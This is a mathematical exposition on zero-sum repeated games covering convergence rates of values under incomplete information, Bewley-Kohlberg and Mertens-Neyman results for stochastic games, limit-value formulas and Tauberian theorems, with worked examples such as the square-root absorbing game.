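De Meyer (2010), in *Price dynamics on a stock market with asymmetric information*, found the same structure in trading. Two risk-neutral traders repeatedly exchange an asset for money, and only one of them knows its final worth L. The price after each round is the expected worth given the past trades, so prices form a martingale. The informed trader in effect chooses how this martingale moves, and each round earns the one-round value of the price change. De Meyer assumes that the trading rule does not depend on the unit of currency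 or on adding a known amount to the asset's worth, along with some technical conditions. The informed trader's total gain divided by √n then tends to

ρ·E[f(Z)·Z],

where f is the increasing function for which f(Z) has the same distribution as L, and ρ is the largest one-round value for a price change with standard deviation at most 1. The trading rule affects only the factor ρ. If L is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then E[f(Z)·Z] is again φ(x_p).

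### Faster convergence

In Zamir's game the limit is flat, so changing the belief does not lower the payoff Player 1 can expect from the non-revealing game later. If the limit is strictly concave, however, every change in the belief lowers the average of u at all remaining stages. Zamir showed that the error is of order (log n)/n when the limit is concave enough. Game 1 from the one-sided case, with u(p) = p(1−p), illustrates why.

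Let Player 2 play an optimal mixed action of the average table at the current posterior. If Player 1's move changes the posterior by d on average, a short calculation shows that he gains at most d/2 at that stage. Because u(p) = p(1−p), the change lowers the expected value of u at each later stage by the expected squared change, which is at least d². With r stages to follow, the net gain is therefore at most

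d/2 − r·d² ≤ 1/(16r).

At the last stage there is no later loss, and Player 1 gains at most 1/4. Summing over all stages gives

n·(v_n(p) − p(1−p)) ≤ 1/4 + (1/16)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) ≤ (5 + ln n)/16.

Player 1 can attain this order. If he chooses his move so that the current stage yields 2p²(1−p)²/(r+1) more than u(p), then n·(v_n(p) − p(1−p)) is at least ½·p²(1−p)²·ln n, by an induction like the one for Zamir's game. The logarithm is hard to see in short games. At p = 1/2, the values for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 3/8 and 1/3, which exceed the limit of 1/4 by exactly 1/(4n).

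In other games, small changes in the belief earn Player 1 nothing. Sandomirskiy describes an example that Victor Domansky and Victoria Kreps solved in 1994. The payoff matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) in state a, and (−1, 0) and (0, 1) in state b. Again u = 0 at every belief, but now Right is optimal for Player 2 whenever p > 1/2, and Left whenever p < 1/2. Suppose that p > 1/2 and Player 2 plays Right. Top yields 0, and Bottom has a positive expected payoff only if it moves the posterior below 1/2. One can check that the expected payoff at each stage is at most the expected fall in min(p, 1−p), so the total over any number of stages is at most min(p, 1−p). Player 1 obtains this amount at the first stage by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b, and gets 0 per stage afterwards. Hence v_n(p) = min(p, 1−p)/n.

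Sandomirskiy generalizes the example to all finite games with u = 0 everywhere. If Player 2 has an optimal action in the non-revealing game that takes only finitely many values as p varies, the error is at most of order 1/n. If the optimal action is unique and changes with p on some interval of priors, the error is of order 1/√n. In Zamir's game, the optimal probability of Left is (2−p)/4, so Player 2 should respond to any change in the belief.

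The same distinction appears in a market model by De Meyer and Hadiza Moussa Saley. Two traders, one of whom knows whether an asset is worth 0 or 1, each name a price, and the higher bidder buys a unit from the other at that bid. If any price is allowed, the informed trader can profit from arbitrarily small price changes, and his total gain grows like √n. If there is a smallest unit of currency, each price change must be at least that large and reveals so much that his total gain stays bounded.

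### Moving in turn

The rate also depends on who sees what, and when. Sorin, in *A Note on the Value of Zero-Sum Sequential Repeated Games*, lets both players have independent private information but makes them move in turn. At each stage Player 1 chooses a row, and Player 2 sees it before choosing a column. Let A_ij(p,q) be the expected entry of the average table. A formula due to Jean-Pierre Ponssard gives the values directly:

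n·v_n = Cav_p max_i Vex_q min_j {A_ij + (n−1)·v_{n−1}}.

Sorin used it to prove that v_n never decreases with n. Player 2 can respond at once to whatever Player 1's row reveals, so Player 1 no longer gains from surprise. Player 2 still gains from it, because his column can depend on l before Player 1 can react, but this gain matters less as the game gets longer. If only Player 1 has private information, neither player gains this way and v_n = Cav u for every n.

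Since v_n increases to its limit v, we only need to bound how far it can lie below. Sorin adds up the functions −min_j A_ij over all rows i and subtracts a constant to obtain a bounded function f with v_1 ≥ v + f. This f is convex in p and in q, and so is min_j A_ij + f for each row i, because the only concave term cancels. Suppose that n·v_n ≥ n·v + f. Convexity in q means that Vex_q does not lower min_j A_ij + f. With u = max_i min_j A_ij, Ponssard's formula therefore gives

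(n+1)·v_{n+1} ≥ Cav_p(u + f + n·v) ≥ Cav_p(u + n·v) + f ≥ (n+1)·v + f.

The second inequality uses the convexity of f in p. The last inequality uses u + n·v ≥ (n+1)·min(u, v) and the Mertens-Zamir equation v = Cav_p min(u, v). So the inequality holds for every n, and dividing by n gives an error of at most K/n for some constant K.

Sorin's example shows that this order is the best possible. Only Player 2 knows the state, and the two states are equally likely. The rows are (0, 1) and (1, −2) in one state, and (1, −2) and (0, 1) in the other. Player 2 can conceal the state by always answering with Right, which holds the expected payoff to −1/2 per stage, whichever row Player 1 chooses. At the last stage he can instead answer with the smaller entry in the true state, for an expected payoff of −1. The total over n stages is then −(n+1)/2, so v_n is exactly 1/(2n) below its limit of −1/2.

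### Unobserved moves and many states

Convergence can be slower when players do not see each other's moves. The error can then be of order n^(−1/3), as derived earlier from the trade-off between payoff and detection. For games with one informed player and general signaling rules, Mertens (1998), in *The speed of convergence in repeated games with incomplete information*, found a worst-case error of order ((ln n)/n)^(1/3). The same trade-off would give this rate if the bound on the total squared movement of beliefs grew like ln n instead of staying constant. For a million stages, 1/√n is 0.001, n^(−1/3) is 0.01 and ((ln n)/n)^(1/3) is about 0.024.

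A large number of states slows convergence even when the players see every move. Neyman proved that his entropy bound, of order √((log d)/n) for d states, is the best possible up to a constant factor when d ≤ 2^n. He combines ℓ independent copies of Zamir's game, which together have 2^ℓ states, and lets Player 1 choose at each stage which copy determines the payoff. Player 1 can play each copy in turn for n/ℓ stages and so guarantee at least the value of Zamir's game with n/ℓ stages. That value is of order √(ℓ/n), while the limit value is 0. With ten copies and 10,000 stages, the guarantee is about 0.0126 at the uniform prior, compared with 0.004 for a single copy.

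With infinitely many states, the entropy of the prior can be infinite. Sandomirskiy (2012), in *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information with Large Sets of States*, determined the slowest possible rate for every prior on a countable set. If ρ_k is the probability of state k, the rate depends on the sum

Σ ρ_k·(ln(1/ρ_k))^(1/2−ε).

Let ε* be the smallest nonnegative number such that the sum is finite for every ε > ε*. The error can decrease as slowly as n^(−1/2+ε*), apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of n. For example, if ρ_k is proportional to 1/(k·(ln k)^(1+β)) for large k, with β between 0 and 1/2, then ε* = 1/2 − β and the slowest rate is about n^(−β). At that rate with β = 0.1, reducing the error tenfold takes about ten billion times as many stages.

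If the prior has a continuous part, the values may not approach Cav u. Sandomirskiy constructs a game with states in the interval from 0 to 1 in which the limit inferior of v_n − Cav u is at least half the probability of the continuous part. The payoff, as a function of the state, is discontinuous everywhere.

The slow rates for countably many states also require infinitely many actions. If there are only |I| rows and |J| columns, rounding every payoff to a multiple of M/n changes v_n and its limit by at most M/n each. States with the same rounded payoff table are then equivalent, and there are at most (2n+1)^(|I||J|) different tables. Neyman's bound for finitely many states therefore gives an error of order √(|I||J|·(log n)/n), however many states there are. Neyman announced a bound of this order, and Sandomirskiy cites a version without the logarithm.

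## Stochastic games: convergence from algebra

When the state is fixed but hidden, the proofs of convergence rely on beliefs moving only by a limited total amount. In a stochastic game, both players know the state, which can keep changing forever, so this argument does not apply. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the values still converge if there are finitely many states and actions. Their proof uses the fact that v_λ solves a finite list of polynomial inequalities, with little analysis of how the players behave. A bounded function of this kind cannot keep oscillating as λ goes to 0.

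### A game with a square root in its value

Suppose we replace each payoff x in Renault's absorbing example from the beginning with 1 − x. In the active state, (Top, Left) then pays 1 and play continues. The action pairs (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) absorb at 0, meaning that the payoff is 0 at that stage and every later one, and (Bottom, Right) absorbs at 1.

Player 1 would like to keep playing Top against Left, but if he never plays Bottom, Player 2 can end the game at 0 by playing Right. Suppose Player 1 plays Bottom with a small probability α at every stage. If Player 2 always plays Left, the game stays in the active state for about 1/α stages, which are worth about λ/α in total. If Player 2 plays Right at once, the game ends at 1 with probability α. Player 1 therefore secures roughly the smaller of λ/α and α, which is largest at α = √λ.

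For the exact value, write v for v_λ and let a = λ + (1−λ)v be the worth of (Top, Left). The one-stage game has rows (a, 0) and (0, 1), so its value is a/(1+a). Setting v = a/(1+a) gives v = (1−v)a, which simplifies to v² = λ(1−v)². Hence

v_λ = √λ/(1+√λ).

Each player's optimal probability of the second action, Bottom or Right, is exactly v_λ. At λ = 0.01 it is 1/11.

A square root cannot appear with only one player. Renault explains why, following a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell. If a single player always uses a fixed action in each state, the discounted payoffs solve a system of linear equations, so they are ratios of polynomials in λ. There are finitely many such plans, and two different ratios of polynomials are equal at only finitely many λ. So one plan is best for all small λ, and v_λ is a ratio of polynomials. With two players, the optimal probabilities can change with λ, as they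 do here.

### Shapley's equation as a finite list of inequalities

For each state k, let v(k) be a number and let x(k) and y(k) be mixed actions of the two players. Suppose that for every column j

Σ_i x_i(k)·[λ·g(k,i,j) + (1−λ)·Σ q(k′|k,i,j)·v(k′)] ≥ v(k),

and for every row i

Σ_j y_j(k)·[λ·g(k,i,j) + (1−λ)·Σ q(k′|k,i,j)·v(k′)] ≤ v(k).

The first set of inequalities means that x(k) guarantees a payoff of at least v(k) in the one-stage game with continuation v, and the second means that y(k) keeps the payoff to at most v(k). Together they imply v = Φ(λ, v), whose only solution is v_λ because Φ(λ, ·) is a contraction. These conditions, including the requirement that x(k) and y(k) be probability distributions, are polynomial equations or inequalities in λ, v, x and y.

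The list of inequalities is finite because the action sets are finite. Each row and each column contributes one inequality per state, and each action contributes one unknown probability. With infinitely many actions, both the list and the number of unknowns would be infinite, and the theorems used below would not apply. The values themselves may then fail to converge, as they do in Vigeral's game with a continuum of actions. Laraki and Sorin point out that the method also fails for infinite state sets.

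A set is semi-algebraic if it is a finite union of sets, each defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The solutions (λ, v, x, y) form such a set. To study v_λ alone, we keep only the pairs (λ, v) for which suitable x and y exist. This is a projection, and by the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem every projection of a semi-algebraic set is semi-algebraic. For example, the projection of the circle X² + Y² = 1 onto the X-axis is the set defined by X² ≤ 1.

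In the square-root game we can carry out this elimination by hand. Let x be the probability of Bottom and y the probability of Right. The four payoff inequalities are

(1−x)a ≥ v, x ≥ v, (1−y)a ≤ v and y ≤ v.

The smallest x that satisfies the second inequality is x = v, so a suitable x exists only if (1−v)a ≥ v. Similarly, a suitable y exists only if (1−v)a ≤ v. Together these conditions give (1−v)a = v, the equation found above, which no longer contains x or y.

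### From inequalities to fractional powers

A polynomial in one variable changes sign only finitely often, so a semi-algebraic subset of a line consists of finitely many points and intervals. This implies that v_λ converges as λ goes to 0. For any state k and number c, the set of λ with v_λ(k) > c is semi-algebraic, so it contains either all sufficiently small λ or none of them. If v_λ(k) had two different limit points as λ goes to 0, it would cross every c between them infinitely often. The function sin(log λ), the discounted counterpart of the oscillating sequence sin(log n), is not semi-algebraic because it equals 0 at infinitely many isolated points near λ = 0.

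Bewley and Kohlberg also found the form of v_λ near 0. For each λ there is only one value v_λ(k), so the graph of v_λ(k) is a curve and contains no open region of the plane. Strict inequalities alone would describe an open region, so on each piece of the curve some non-trivial polynomial equation in λ and v must hold. By a classical theorem of Puiseux, the solutions of such an equation near λ = 0 are series in a fractional power of λ. Since v_λ is bounded, negative powers cannot occur, and

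v_λ(k) = Σ_{m≥0} r_m(k)·λ^(m/M)

for all sufficiently small λ, where M is a positive integer. The limit is r_0(k). In the square-root game, M = 2 and the series is √λ − λ + λ^(3/2) − …

*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) states that every bounded semi-algebraic function on the interval from 0 to 1 has such an expansion near 0. One can also choose optimal strategies whose probabilities have such expansions. Bewley and Kohlberg's *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* derives the expansion from Tarski's principle. Under this principle, any statement about polynomial equations and inequalities that holds for the real numbers also holds in every other real closed field, a number system with the same basic algebraic properties. Series in fractional powers of a variable form such a field. Shapley's theorem that a discounted game has a value therefore still applies when the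 interest rate is that variable, and the value is then a series.

The first power of λ after the constant term determines how fast v_λ converges. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, calls its exponent the order of the game. If the order is s, the distance between v_λ and its limit is at most a constant times λ^s. The square-root game has order 1/2. Ziliotto cites a lower bound on the order due to Miquel Oliu-Barton,

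s ≥ (|K||I|)^(−√(|K||I|)).

For three states and two actions, this guarantees an order of only about 0.012.

The expansion also bounds the total variation of v_λ. Differentiating it term by term shows that the slope of v_λ is at most C·λ^(1/M − 1) for some constant C. The slope may become infinite at 0, but its integral is finite, so the sum of ‖v_{λ_{i+1}} − v_{λ_i}‖ is finite for every sequence of discount rates λ_i that decreases to 0. In the square-root game, the discounted value changes by about 1/(2n^(3/2)) when λ goes from 1/n to 1/(n+1), and these changes have a finite sum. Neyman proved that if v_λ has finite total variation, then v_n converges to the same limit.

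### The same game over n stages

In the square-root game we can also find the behaviour of v_n directly. Let V_n = n·v_n be the total value. With n + 1 stages to play, the one-stage game has rows (1+V_n, 0) and (0, n+1), so

V_{n+1} = (1+V_n)(n+1)/(n+2+V_n).

Starting from V_0 = 0, this gives v_1 = 1/2, v_2 = 3/7 and v_3 = 13/34. To see the long-run trend, subtract V_n from both sides:

V_{n+1} − V_n = (n+1 − V_n − V_n²)/(n+2+V_n).

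As long as V_n is well below √n, the total grows by a sizeable amount per stage. If V_n rises above √n, the total starts to fall. This suggests that V_n stays close to √n, and in fact

√n − 1 ≤ V_n ≤ √n for every n.

The proof is by induction. The recursion gives a larger V_{n+1} when V_n is larger, so it is enough to substitute the two bounds. For the upper bound we need (1+√n)·√(n+1) ≤ n+2+√n, which follows by squaring both sides. The lower bound reduces to √(n+1)·(1+√n) ≥ 1, which is clearly true. Dividing by n, we get

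1/√n − 1/n ≤ v_n ≤ 1/√n.

For n = 100, v_n lies between 0.09 and 0.10, and the discounted value at λ = 1/100 is about 0.091.

The finite-horizon values do not always follow a fractional power. Bewley and Kohlberg gave an example, which Renault mentions, in which v_n is close to (ln n)/n. We can get the same behaviour from a game with one active state. (Top, Left) pays 0, (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) pay 1, and play continues after all three. (Bottom, Right) absorbs at −1. The recursion is

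V_{n+1} = V_n + 1/(n+3+V_n),

so V_n grows like ln n. The discounted value of this game is close to λ for small λ. Both v_n and v_λ tend to 0, but v_n is larger than v_{1/n} by a factor of about ln n, and no series in fractional powers of 1/n has this leading term.

### A strategy that adjusts its own discount rate

In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman (1982) state the stronger theorem that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. They had published the full proof in 1981. The theorem gives a second way to pass from v_λ to v_n, because v_n converges whenever a uniform value exists.

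To guarantee this value, Player 1 may need a strategy that depends on past play. In the Big Match, v_n = 1/2 for every n, but he cannot guarantee more than 0 with a strategy that depends only on the current stage and state. In Mertens and Neyman's strategy, he plays optimally for a discount rate that he adjusts as the game goes on.

Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and fix a small ε > 0. At stage t, Player 1 uses an optimal action for the discounted game with rate λ_t. He then observes the payoff g_t and the new state k_{t+1}, and updates a score:

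d_{t+1} = max{d_1, d_t + g_t − v_{λ_t}(k_{t+1}) + 4ε}.

The next rate λ_{t+1} solves D(λ_{t+1}) = d_{t+1}, where D is a fixed decreasing function. Player 1 becomes more patient after good payoffs, which raise the score, and gives more weight to the present after bad ones.

The function D has to meet two requirements. It must be steep enough that a one-stage change in the score changes v_λ by at most ελ_t, and its integral near 0 must be finite. Finite total variation makes both possible. Let ψ(s) be a bound on the slope of v_λ at λ = s, with a finite integral. In Renault's version of the proof,

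D(y) = (12/ε)·∫_y^{λ_0} ψ(s)/s ds + 1/√y.

The first term makes D steep wherever v_λ may change quickly. If we integrate this term over y from 0 to λ_0 and exchange the order of integration, the factor 1/s cancels, leaving 12/ε times the integral of ψ, which is finite.

Player 1's position at stage t is measured by

Z_t = v_{λ_t}(k_t) − φ(λ_t), where φ(λ) = ∫_0^λ D(y) dy − λD(λ).

The correction φ(λ) goes to 0 with λ. Since Player 1 plays optimally for the rate λ_t, the expected value of the next state is below the current state's value by at most λ_t times the expected surplus g_t − v_{λ_t}(k_{t+1}). The slope of φ is −λ times the slope of D, so updating the score lowers φ by at least λ_t times this surplus, plus 4ελ_t, minus an error of at most ελ_t. The surplus terms cancel, and changing the rate inside v lowers Z_t by at most another ελ_t, so Z_t rises by at least 2ελ_t in expectation.

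But Z_t can never exceed 1, so the expected sum of all the rates λ_t is at most 1/ε. The score can therefore be at its minimum d_1 for only about 1/(ελ_1) stages on average. At every other stage, the update rule gives

g_t = v_{λ_t}(k_{t+1}) − 4ε + (d_{t+1} − d_t).

The score never ends below its initial value d_1, so its changes over a long game sum to at least zero. Because Z_t rises on average, the values v_{λ_t}(k_t) stay above v_{λ_1}(k_1) − ε in expectation. Player 1's average payoff is therefore at least the limit value minus 8ε in every sufficiently long game, whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 has a corresponding strategy, so the uniform value exists.

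In 2026, Neyman used this theorem to show that the value of a finite stochastic game is uniformly continuous in the stage weights, as long as the weights never increase over time. For each ε > 0, the players also have ε-optimal strategies that vary uniformly continuously with the weights.

### A formula for the limit

The algebraic proof shows that the limit exists but gives no practical way to find it. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) reduces the problem to one matrix game for each starting state, with a parameter z representing a guess at the value.

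Let a and b be plans that prescribe one fixed action in each state for Player 1 and Player 2. They determine a matrix Q(a,b) of transition probabilities between the states and a vector g(a,b) of payoffs. The discounted payoffs solve a linear system, and by Cramer's rule the payoff from state k is a ratio num(a,b)/den(a,b). The denominator is the determinant of Id − (1−λ)·Q(a,b), where Id is the identity matrix, and the numerator is the determinant of the same matrix with λ·g(a,b) in column k. Let W_λ(z) be the matrix with a row for each plan a, a column for each plan b, and entries

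num(a,b) − z·den(a,b).

The denominator is always positive, so an entry is positive exactly when the pair of plans yields more than z. Attia and Oliu-Barton prove that v_λ(k) is the only z with val(W_λ(z)) = 0. An optimal strategy of Player 1 in the discounted game randomizes separately in each state, which defines a lottery over plans. Because determinants are linear in each row, this lottery guarantees Player 1 at least 0 in the matrix game when z = v_λ(k). Player 2's optimal strategy likewise holds Player 1 to at most 0, so the value is 0. Since den(a,b) is at least λ^|K|, raising z lowers every entry and therefore the value, so the solution is unique.

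For the limit, they define

F(z) = lim val(W_λ(z))/λ^|K| as λ goes to 0,

which may be infinite. The limit value is the unique number w such that F(z) > 0 for z < w and F(z) < 0 for z > w.

To prove that F(z) exists, Attia and Oliu-Barton use a formula by Lloyd Shapley and Roger Snow. The value of a matrix equals the determinant of one of its square submatrices divided by the sum of that submatrix's cofactors. For fixed z, the entries of W_λ(z) are polynomials in λ, so each submatrix gives a ratio of polynomials. There are finitely many submatrices, and the value depends continuously on λ, so it can switch from one ratio to another only where the two are equal. For small λ, no more switches occur, and a single ratio gives the value. The resulting proof of convergence does not need semi-algebraic sets. This is the only step of the proof that fails for infinite action sets, because there are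 then infinitely many submatrices.

In the square-root game, we can drop repeated rows and columns and take out a factor λ². What remains has rows (λ(1−z), −z) and (−z, 1−z). For z between 0 and 1 its value is

(λ(1−z)² − z²)/(1+z+λ(1−z)),

which is 0 exactly when z² = λ(1−z)², as before. There are three states, so we still have to divide by λ. As λ goes to 0, the result tends to −∞ for every z > 0 and to +∞ for every z < 0, while F(0) = 1. The sign changes at 0, which is the limit value.

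For other games, one can find the sign change by repeatedly halving an interval. The work at each step grows with the number of plans, which is exponential in the number of states. With ten states and two actions per player in each, W_λ(z) has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

### Which numbers can be limit values

A matrix game with rational payoffs has a rational value, by the Shapley-Snow formula. The limit value of a stochastic game with rational payoffs and transition probabilities can be irrational, but it is always algebraic, that is, a root of a non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients. In games with private information on both sides, by contrast, integer payoffs can lead to a transcendental limit, as we saw.

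An absorbing game is a stochastic game with only one non-absorbing state. In *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) prove that if each player has m actions and the data are rational, the possible limit values of absorbing games are exactly the real algebraic numbers of degree at most m. The degree of an algebraic number is the lowest degree of a non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root. Oliu-Barton had proved in 2021 that the degree cannot exceed m, and in 2023 he and Vigeral conjectured that every real algebraic number of degree m is a limit value.

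The proof uses games in which every pair of actions (i, j) has a positive probability q_ij of ending in an absorbing state, with payoff w_ij. For patient players, the payoffs before absorption have negligible weight, and the limit value is the only z for which the matrix with entries

q_ij·(w_ij − z)

has value 0. By the Shapley-Snow formula, the determinant of some square submatrix must then be 0. This determinant is a polynomial in z of degree at most m, which explains the upper bound for these games.

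For m = 2, Oliu-Barton and Vigeral had found a game with limit value √2. The action pair (Top, Left) absorbs at 2 with probability 1/2; otherwise it pays 0 and play continues. (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) absorb at 1, and (Bottom, Right) absorbs at 2. The matrix has rows ((2−z)/2, 1−z) and (1−z, 2−z). At z = √2, each player can secure exactly 0 by choosing their first action with probability √2/(1+√2) ≈ 0.59.

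In their general construction, Asadi and Chatterjee start from a number α of degree m and look for two rational matrices A and Q such that A − αQ has value 0. To find them, they represent multiplication by suitable polynomials as matrices, treating two polynomials as equal if they differ by a multiple of the minimal polynomial of α. They choose the matrices so that each player has a mixed action that yields an expected payoff of 0 against every opposing action. After scaling, the entries of Q are the absorption probabilities, and the ratios A_ij/Q_ij are the absorbing payoffs.

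For the cube root of 3, this produces a game with three actions per player. The absorbing payoff is 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The probability of absorption is 3/4 above the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else, and all payoffs before absorption are 0. Player 1 chooses the rows with probabilities proportional to 1, α and α². Against the first column, the weighted sum is then proportional to

(3−α) + α(1−α) + α²(1−α) = 3 − α³ = 0,

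and the other two columns give the same result.

Random absorption matters in these examples. If transitions are deterministic and one player has fewer than three actions, an absorbing game with rational payoffs always has a rational limit value, as the square-root game does. Oliu-Barton and Vigeral found a deterministic game with three actions per player and an irrational limit value. It is still not known which limit values deterministic absorbing games can have.

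## Comparing finite horizons with discounting

For stochastic games, we found the limit of v_λ before turning to v_n. Many other proofs do the same because v_λ, unlike v_n, is the fixed point of a single map, and one can study how this point moves as λ goes to 0. To carry a result over to v_n, we compare v_n with v_λ at λ = 1/n.

### From v_λ to v_n

Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Let w_n be the value of v_λ at λ = 1/n, and let e_n = ‖v_n − w_n‖. Since v_n = Φ(1/n, v_{n−1}) and w_n = Φ(1/n, w_n), the contraction property gives

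e_n ≤ (1 − 1/n)·‖v_{n−1} − w_n‖ ≤ (1 − 1/n)·(e_{n−1} + ‖w_n − w_{n−1}‖),

and therefore

n·e_n ≤ (n−1)·(e_{n−1} + ‖w_n − w_{n−1}‖).

Both v_1 and w_1 are the value of a single stage, so e_1 = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly, we get

e_n ≤ (1/n)·Σ_{m=2}^{n} (m−1)·‖w_m − w_{m−1}‖.

Suppose the changes ‖w_m − w_{m−1}‖ have a finite sum S. For any fixed N, the terms with m ≤ N contribute at most N·S/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. The later terms contribute at most the sum of all changes after N, which is small if N is large. So e_n tends to 0, and v_n converges to the limit of w_n. This completes the convergence proof for finite stochastic games, where v_λ has finite total variation.

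The inequality also bounds how fast e_n converges to 0. In a game of order s, the change from w_{m−1} to w_m is at most a constant times m^(−1−s), so e_n is at most of order n^(−s) if s < 1, and at most of order (ln n)/n if s = 1. The game with v_λ close to λ and v_n close to (ln n)/n attains the (ln n)/n bound. In the square-root game, which has order 1/2, the bound is of order 1/√n, but the actual distance is at most 1/n.

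The same calculation yields a strategy for finite stochastic games. When r stages remain, Player 1 plays as he would in the discounted game with λ = 1/r. The payoff this guarantees over n stages satisfies the same inequality as v_n, so it tends to the limit value. Ziliotto (2016) proved this result in *Tauberian theorems for general iterations of operators*. It was new even for games with equally weighted stages.

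### When the changes are only of order 1/n

Every game satisfies a weaker bound on the changes in v_λ. If we replace λ by μ in the one-stage game with continuation v_λ, its value changes by at most |λ−μ|. Hence

‖v_λ − v_μ‖ ≤ |λ−μ| + (1−μ)·‖v_λ − v_μ‖, or ‖v_λ − v_μ‖ ≤ |λ−μ|/μ.

With λ = 1/n and μ = 1/(n−1), this gives ‖w_n − w_{n−1}‖ ≤ 1/n, and the sum of 1/n is infinite.

If ‖w_n − w_{n−1}‖ ≤ C/n for some constant C, we can conclude only that e_n ≤ C. This is trivial for C = 1, because both values lie between 0 and 1. But if C = 0.05 and w_n oscillated forever between 0 and 1, then v_n would stay within 0.05 of w_n and so would oscillate too. We use this below in a counterexample. If n·‖w_n − w_{n−1}‖ tends to 0, then e_n also tends to 0, even if the total variation is infinite.

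### One player

Finite variation is a condition on how v_λ approaches its limit. A fixed bounded sequence of payoffs needs no such condition. Hardy and Littlewood proved in 1914 that the average of the first n terms converges if and only if the discounted average does, and that the limits are the same. Convergence of the n-term averages easily implies convergence of the discounted average, because the discounted average is one of the mixtures of n-term averages described earlier, with weight λ²n(1−λ)^(n−1) on horizon n. The converse is a Tauberian theorem, which deduces the convergence of ordinary averages from that of smoother ones.

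If a player chooses the sequence of payoffs, the best choice for n stages may differ from the best choice for λ = 1/n. In *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992), Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin studied one player who moves through a possibly infinite set of states, where the current state determines the payoff and the possible next states. They proved that v_n converges uniformly over states if and only if v_λ does, and that the limits are the same. Uniform convergence of v_n means that for each ε > 0, there is a horizon beyond which v_n is within ε of its limit for every starting state.

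Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010), in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*, adapted the proof to continuous time. The proof uses the mixture formula and the fact that the limit value v cannot rise along a play. If the player can reach z′ from z, then v(z) ≥ v(z′), since reaching z′ takes only finitely many stages.

Suppose that v_n converges uniformly to v. No play from z averages more than v_n(z) over n stages. For small λ, the discounted payoff puts almost all its weight on averages over long horizons, so v_λ(z) can exceed v(z) only slightly. For the opposite bound, we need a single play that does well over many horizons. Take a nearly optimal play for n stages, and let z_s be the state after s stages. The remaining stages average at most about v(z_s), which is at most v(z). Since the whole play averages about v(z), the first s stages must average at least about v(z), unless s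 is a tiny share of n. This holds for every s from εn to (1−ε)n, and the discount rate 1/(n√ε) puts almost all the weight on those horizons.

Suppose that v_λ converges uniformly to v. If v_n(z) exceeded v(z) by ε for arbitrarily large n, we could take a nearly optimal n-stage play and remove the stages up to the last time its running average payoff was below v_n(z) − ε/2. A fixed share of the n stages would remain. From the state reached at that time, the average payoff would be at least v(z) + ε/2 over every remaining horizon, so for some small fixed λ the discounted payoff would be clearly above v(z). This is impossible because v_λ at that state is close to the value of v there, which is at most v(z).

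If instead v_n(z) were below v(z) by ε, every play from z would have low averages over all horizons slightly shorter than n. At λ = 1/n, these horizons have a fixed positive share of the weight. By the bound just proved, other long horizons cannot offset these low averages, so v_λ(z) would stay below v(z) by a fixed amount.

These arguments need uniform convergence because the state reached along the play depends on n. A simple example shows what happens without it. At the start, the player picks a number n, and then receives 0 for n stages, 1 for the next n stages and 0 forever after. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, uses this choice as a building block for larger examples. The stages that pay 1 never outnumber the earlier stages that pay 0, so no average exceeds 1/2. Over 2n stages, the choice n attains this average, and the finite-horizon values tend to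 1/2. With discounting, the choice n yields

x − x², where x = (1−λ)^n.

This is at most 1/4, and the player can bring x close to 1/2 when λ is small, so v_λ tends to 1/4. Both families of values converge at every state, but not uniformly, because just before the n stages that pay 1, the n-stage value is 1 while the limit value is 0. Oliu Barton and Vigeral describe a continuous-time counterpart, in which a vehicle that can accelerate but not brake should spend as much time as possible between two points.

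### Two players

With an opponent, neither player can choose the whole play, so the previous argument no longer works. Ziliotto (2015), in *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games*, used only the properties of the Shapley operator. Let Ψ be any non-expansive map on a complete normed space, and suppose that for some constant C

‖λΨ(f/λ) − μΨ(f/μ)‖ ≤ C·|λ−μ| for all f and all λ, μ in (0, 1].

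Let v_n = Ψ^n(0)/n, and let v_λ be the solution of v_λ = λΨ((1−λ)v_λ/λ). Then v_n converges in norm as n → ∞ if and only if v_λ converges in norm as λ → 0, and the limits are the same.

Shapley operators satisfy the condition when payoffs are bounded, because λΨ(f/λ) is the value of a one-stage game in which λ multiplies only the current payoff. The sets of states and actions may be infinite, but the theorem then also requires that the n-stage and discounted games have values that satisfy the usual recursions, and that Ψ map measurable functions to measurable functions. For these operators, convergence in norm again means uniform convergence over states.

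To see why the theorem holds, compare v_n and w_n over a block of t stages. We can write v_n as the value of t stages of weight 1/n each, followed by v_{n−t} with the remaining weight. Similarly, w_n is the value of t stages with slightly declining weights, followed by w_n itself. The stage weights differ by at most t²/(2n²) in total, so

n·e_n ≤ (n−t)·(e_{n−t} + ‖w_n − w_{n−t}‖) + t²/(2n).

Let t = εn, ignoring rounding. If w_n converges, then ‖w_n − w_{n−t}‖ ≤ ε² for all large n, and each block adds at most (3/2)·ε²n to n·e_n. We repeat the comparison at (1−ε)n, (1−ε)²n and so on. These horizons shrink geometrically, so the blocks together add at most (3/2)·εn. Hence e_n is eventually below 2ε. Finite variation is no longer necessary, because small fluctuations of w_n within a block do not add up.

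If we know instead that v_n converges, we use ‖v_{n−t} − w_n‖ ≤ e_n + ‖v_n − v_{n−t}‖ in the same comparison. This gives

ε·e_n ≤ ‖v_n − v_{n−t}‖ + ε²/2,

so e_n ≤ ε once ‖v_n − v_{n−t}‖ ≤ ε²/2. Discount rates between 1/n and 1/(n−1) cause no difficulty, since v_λ changes by at most 1/n between them.

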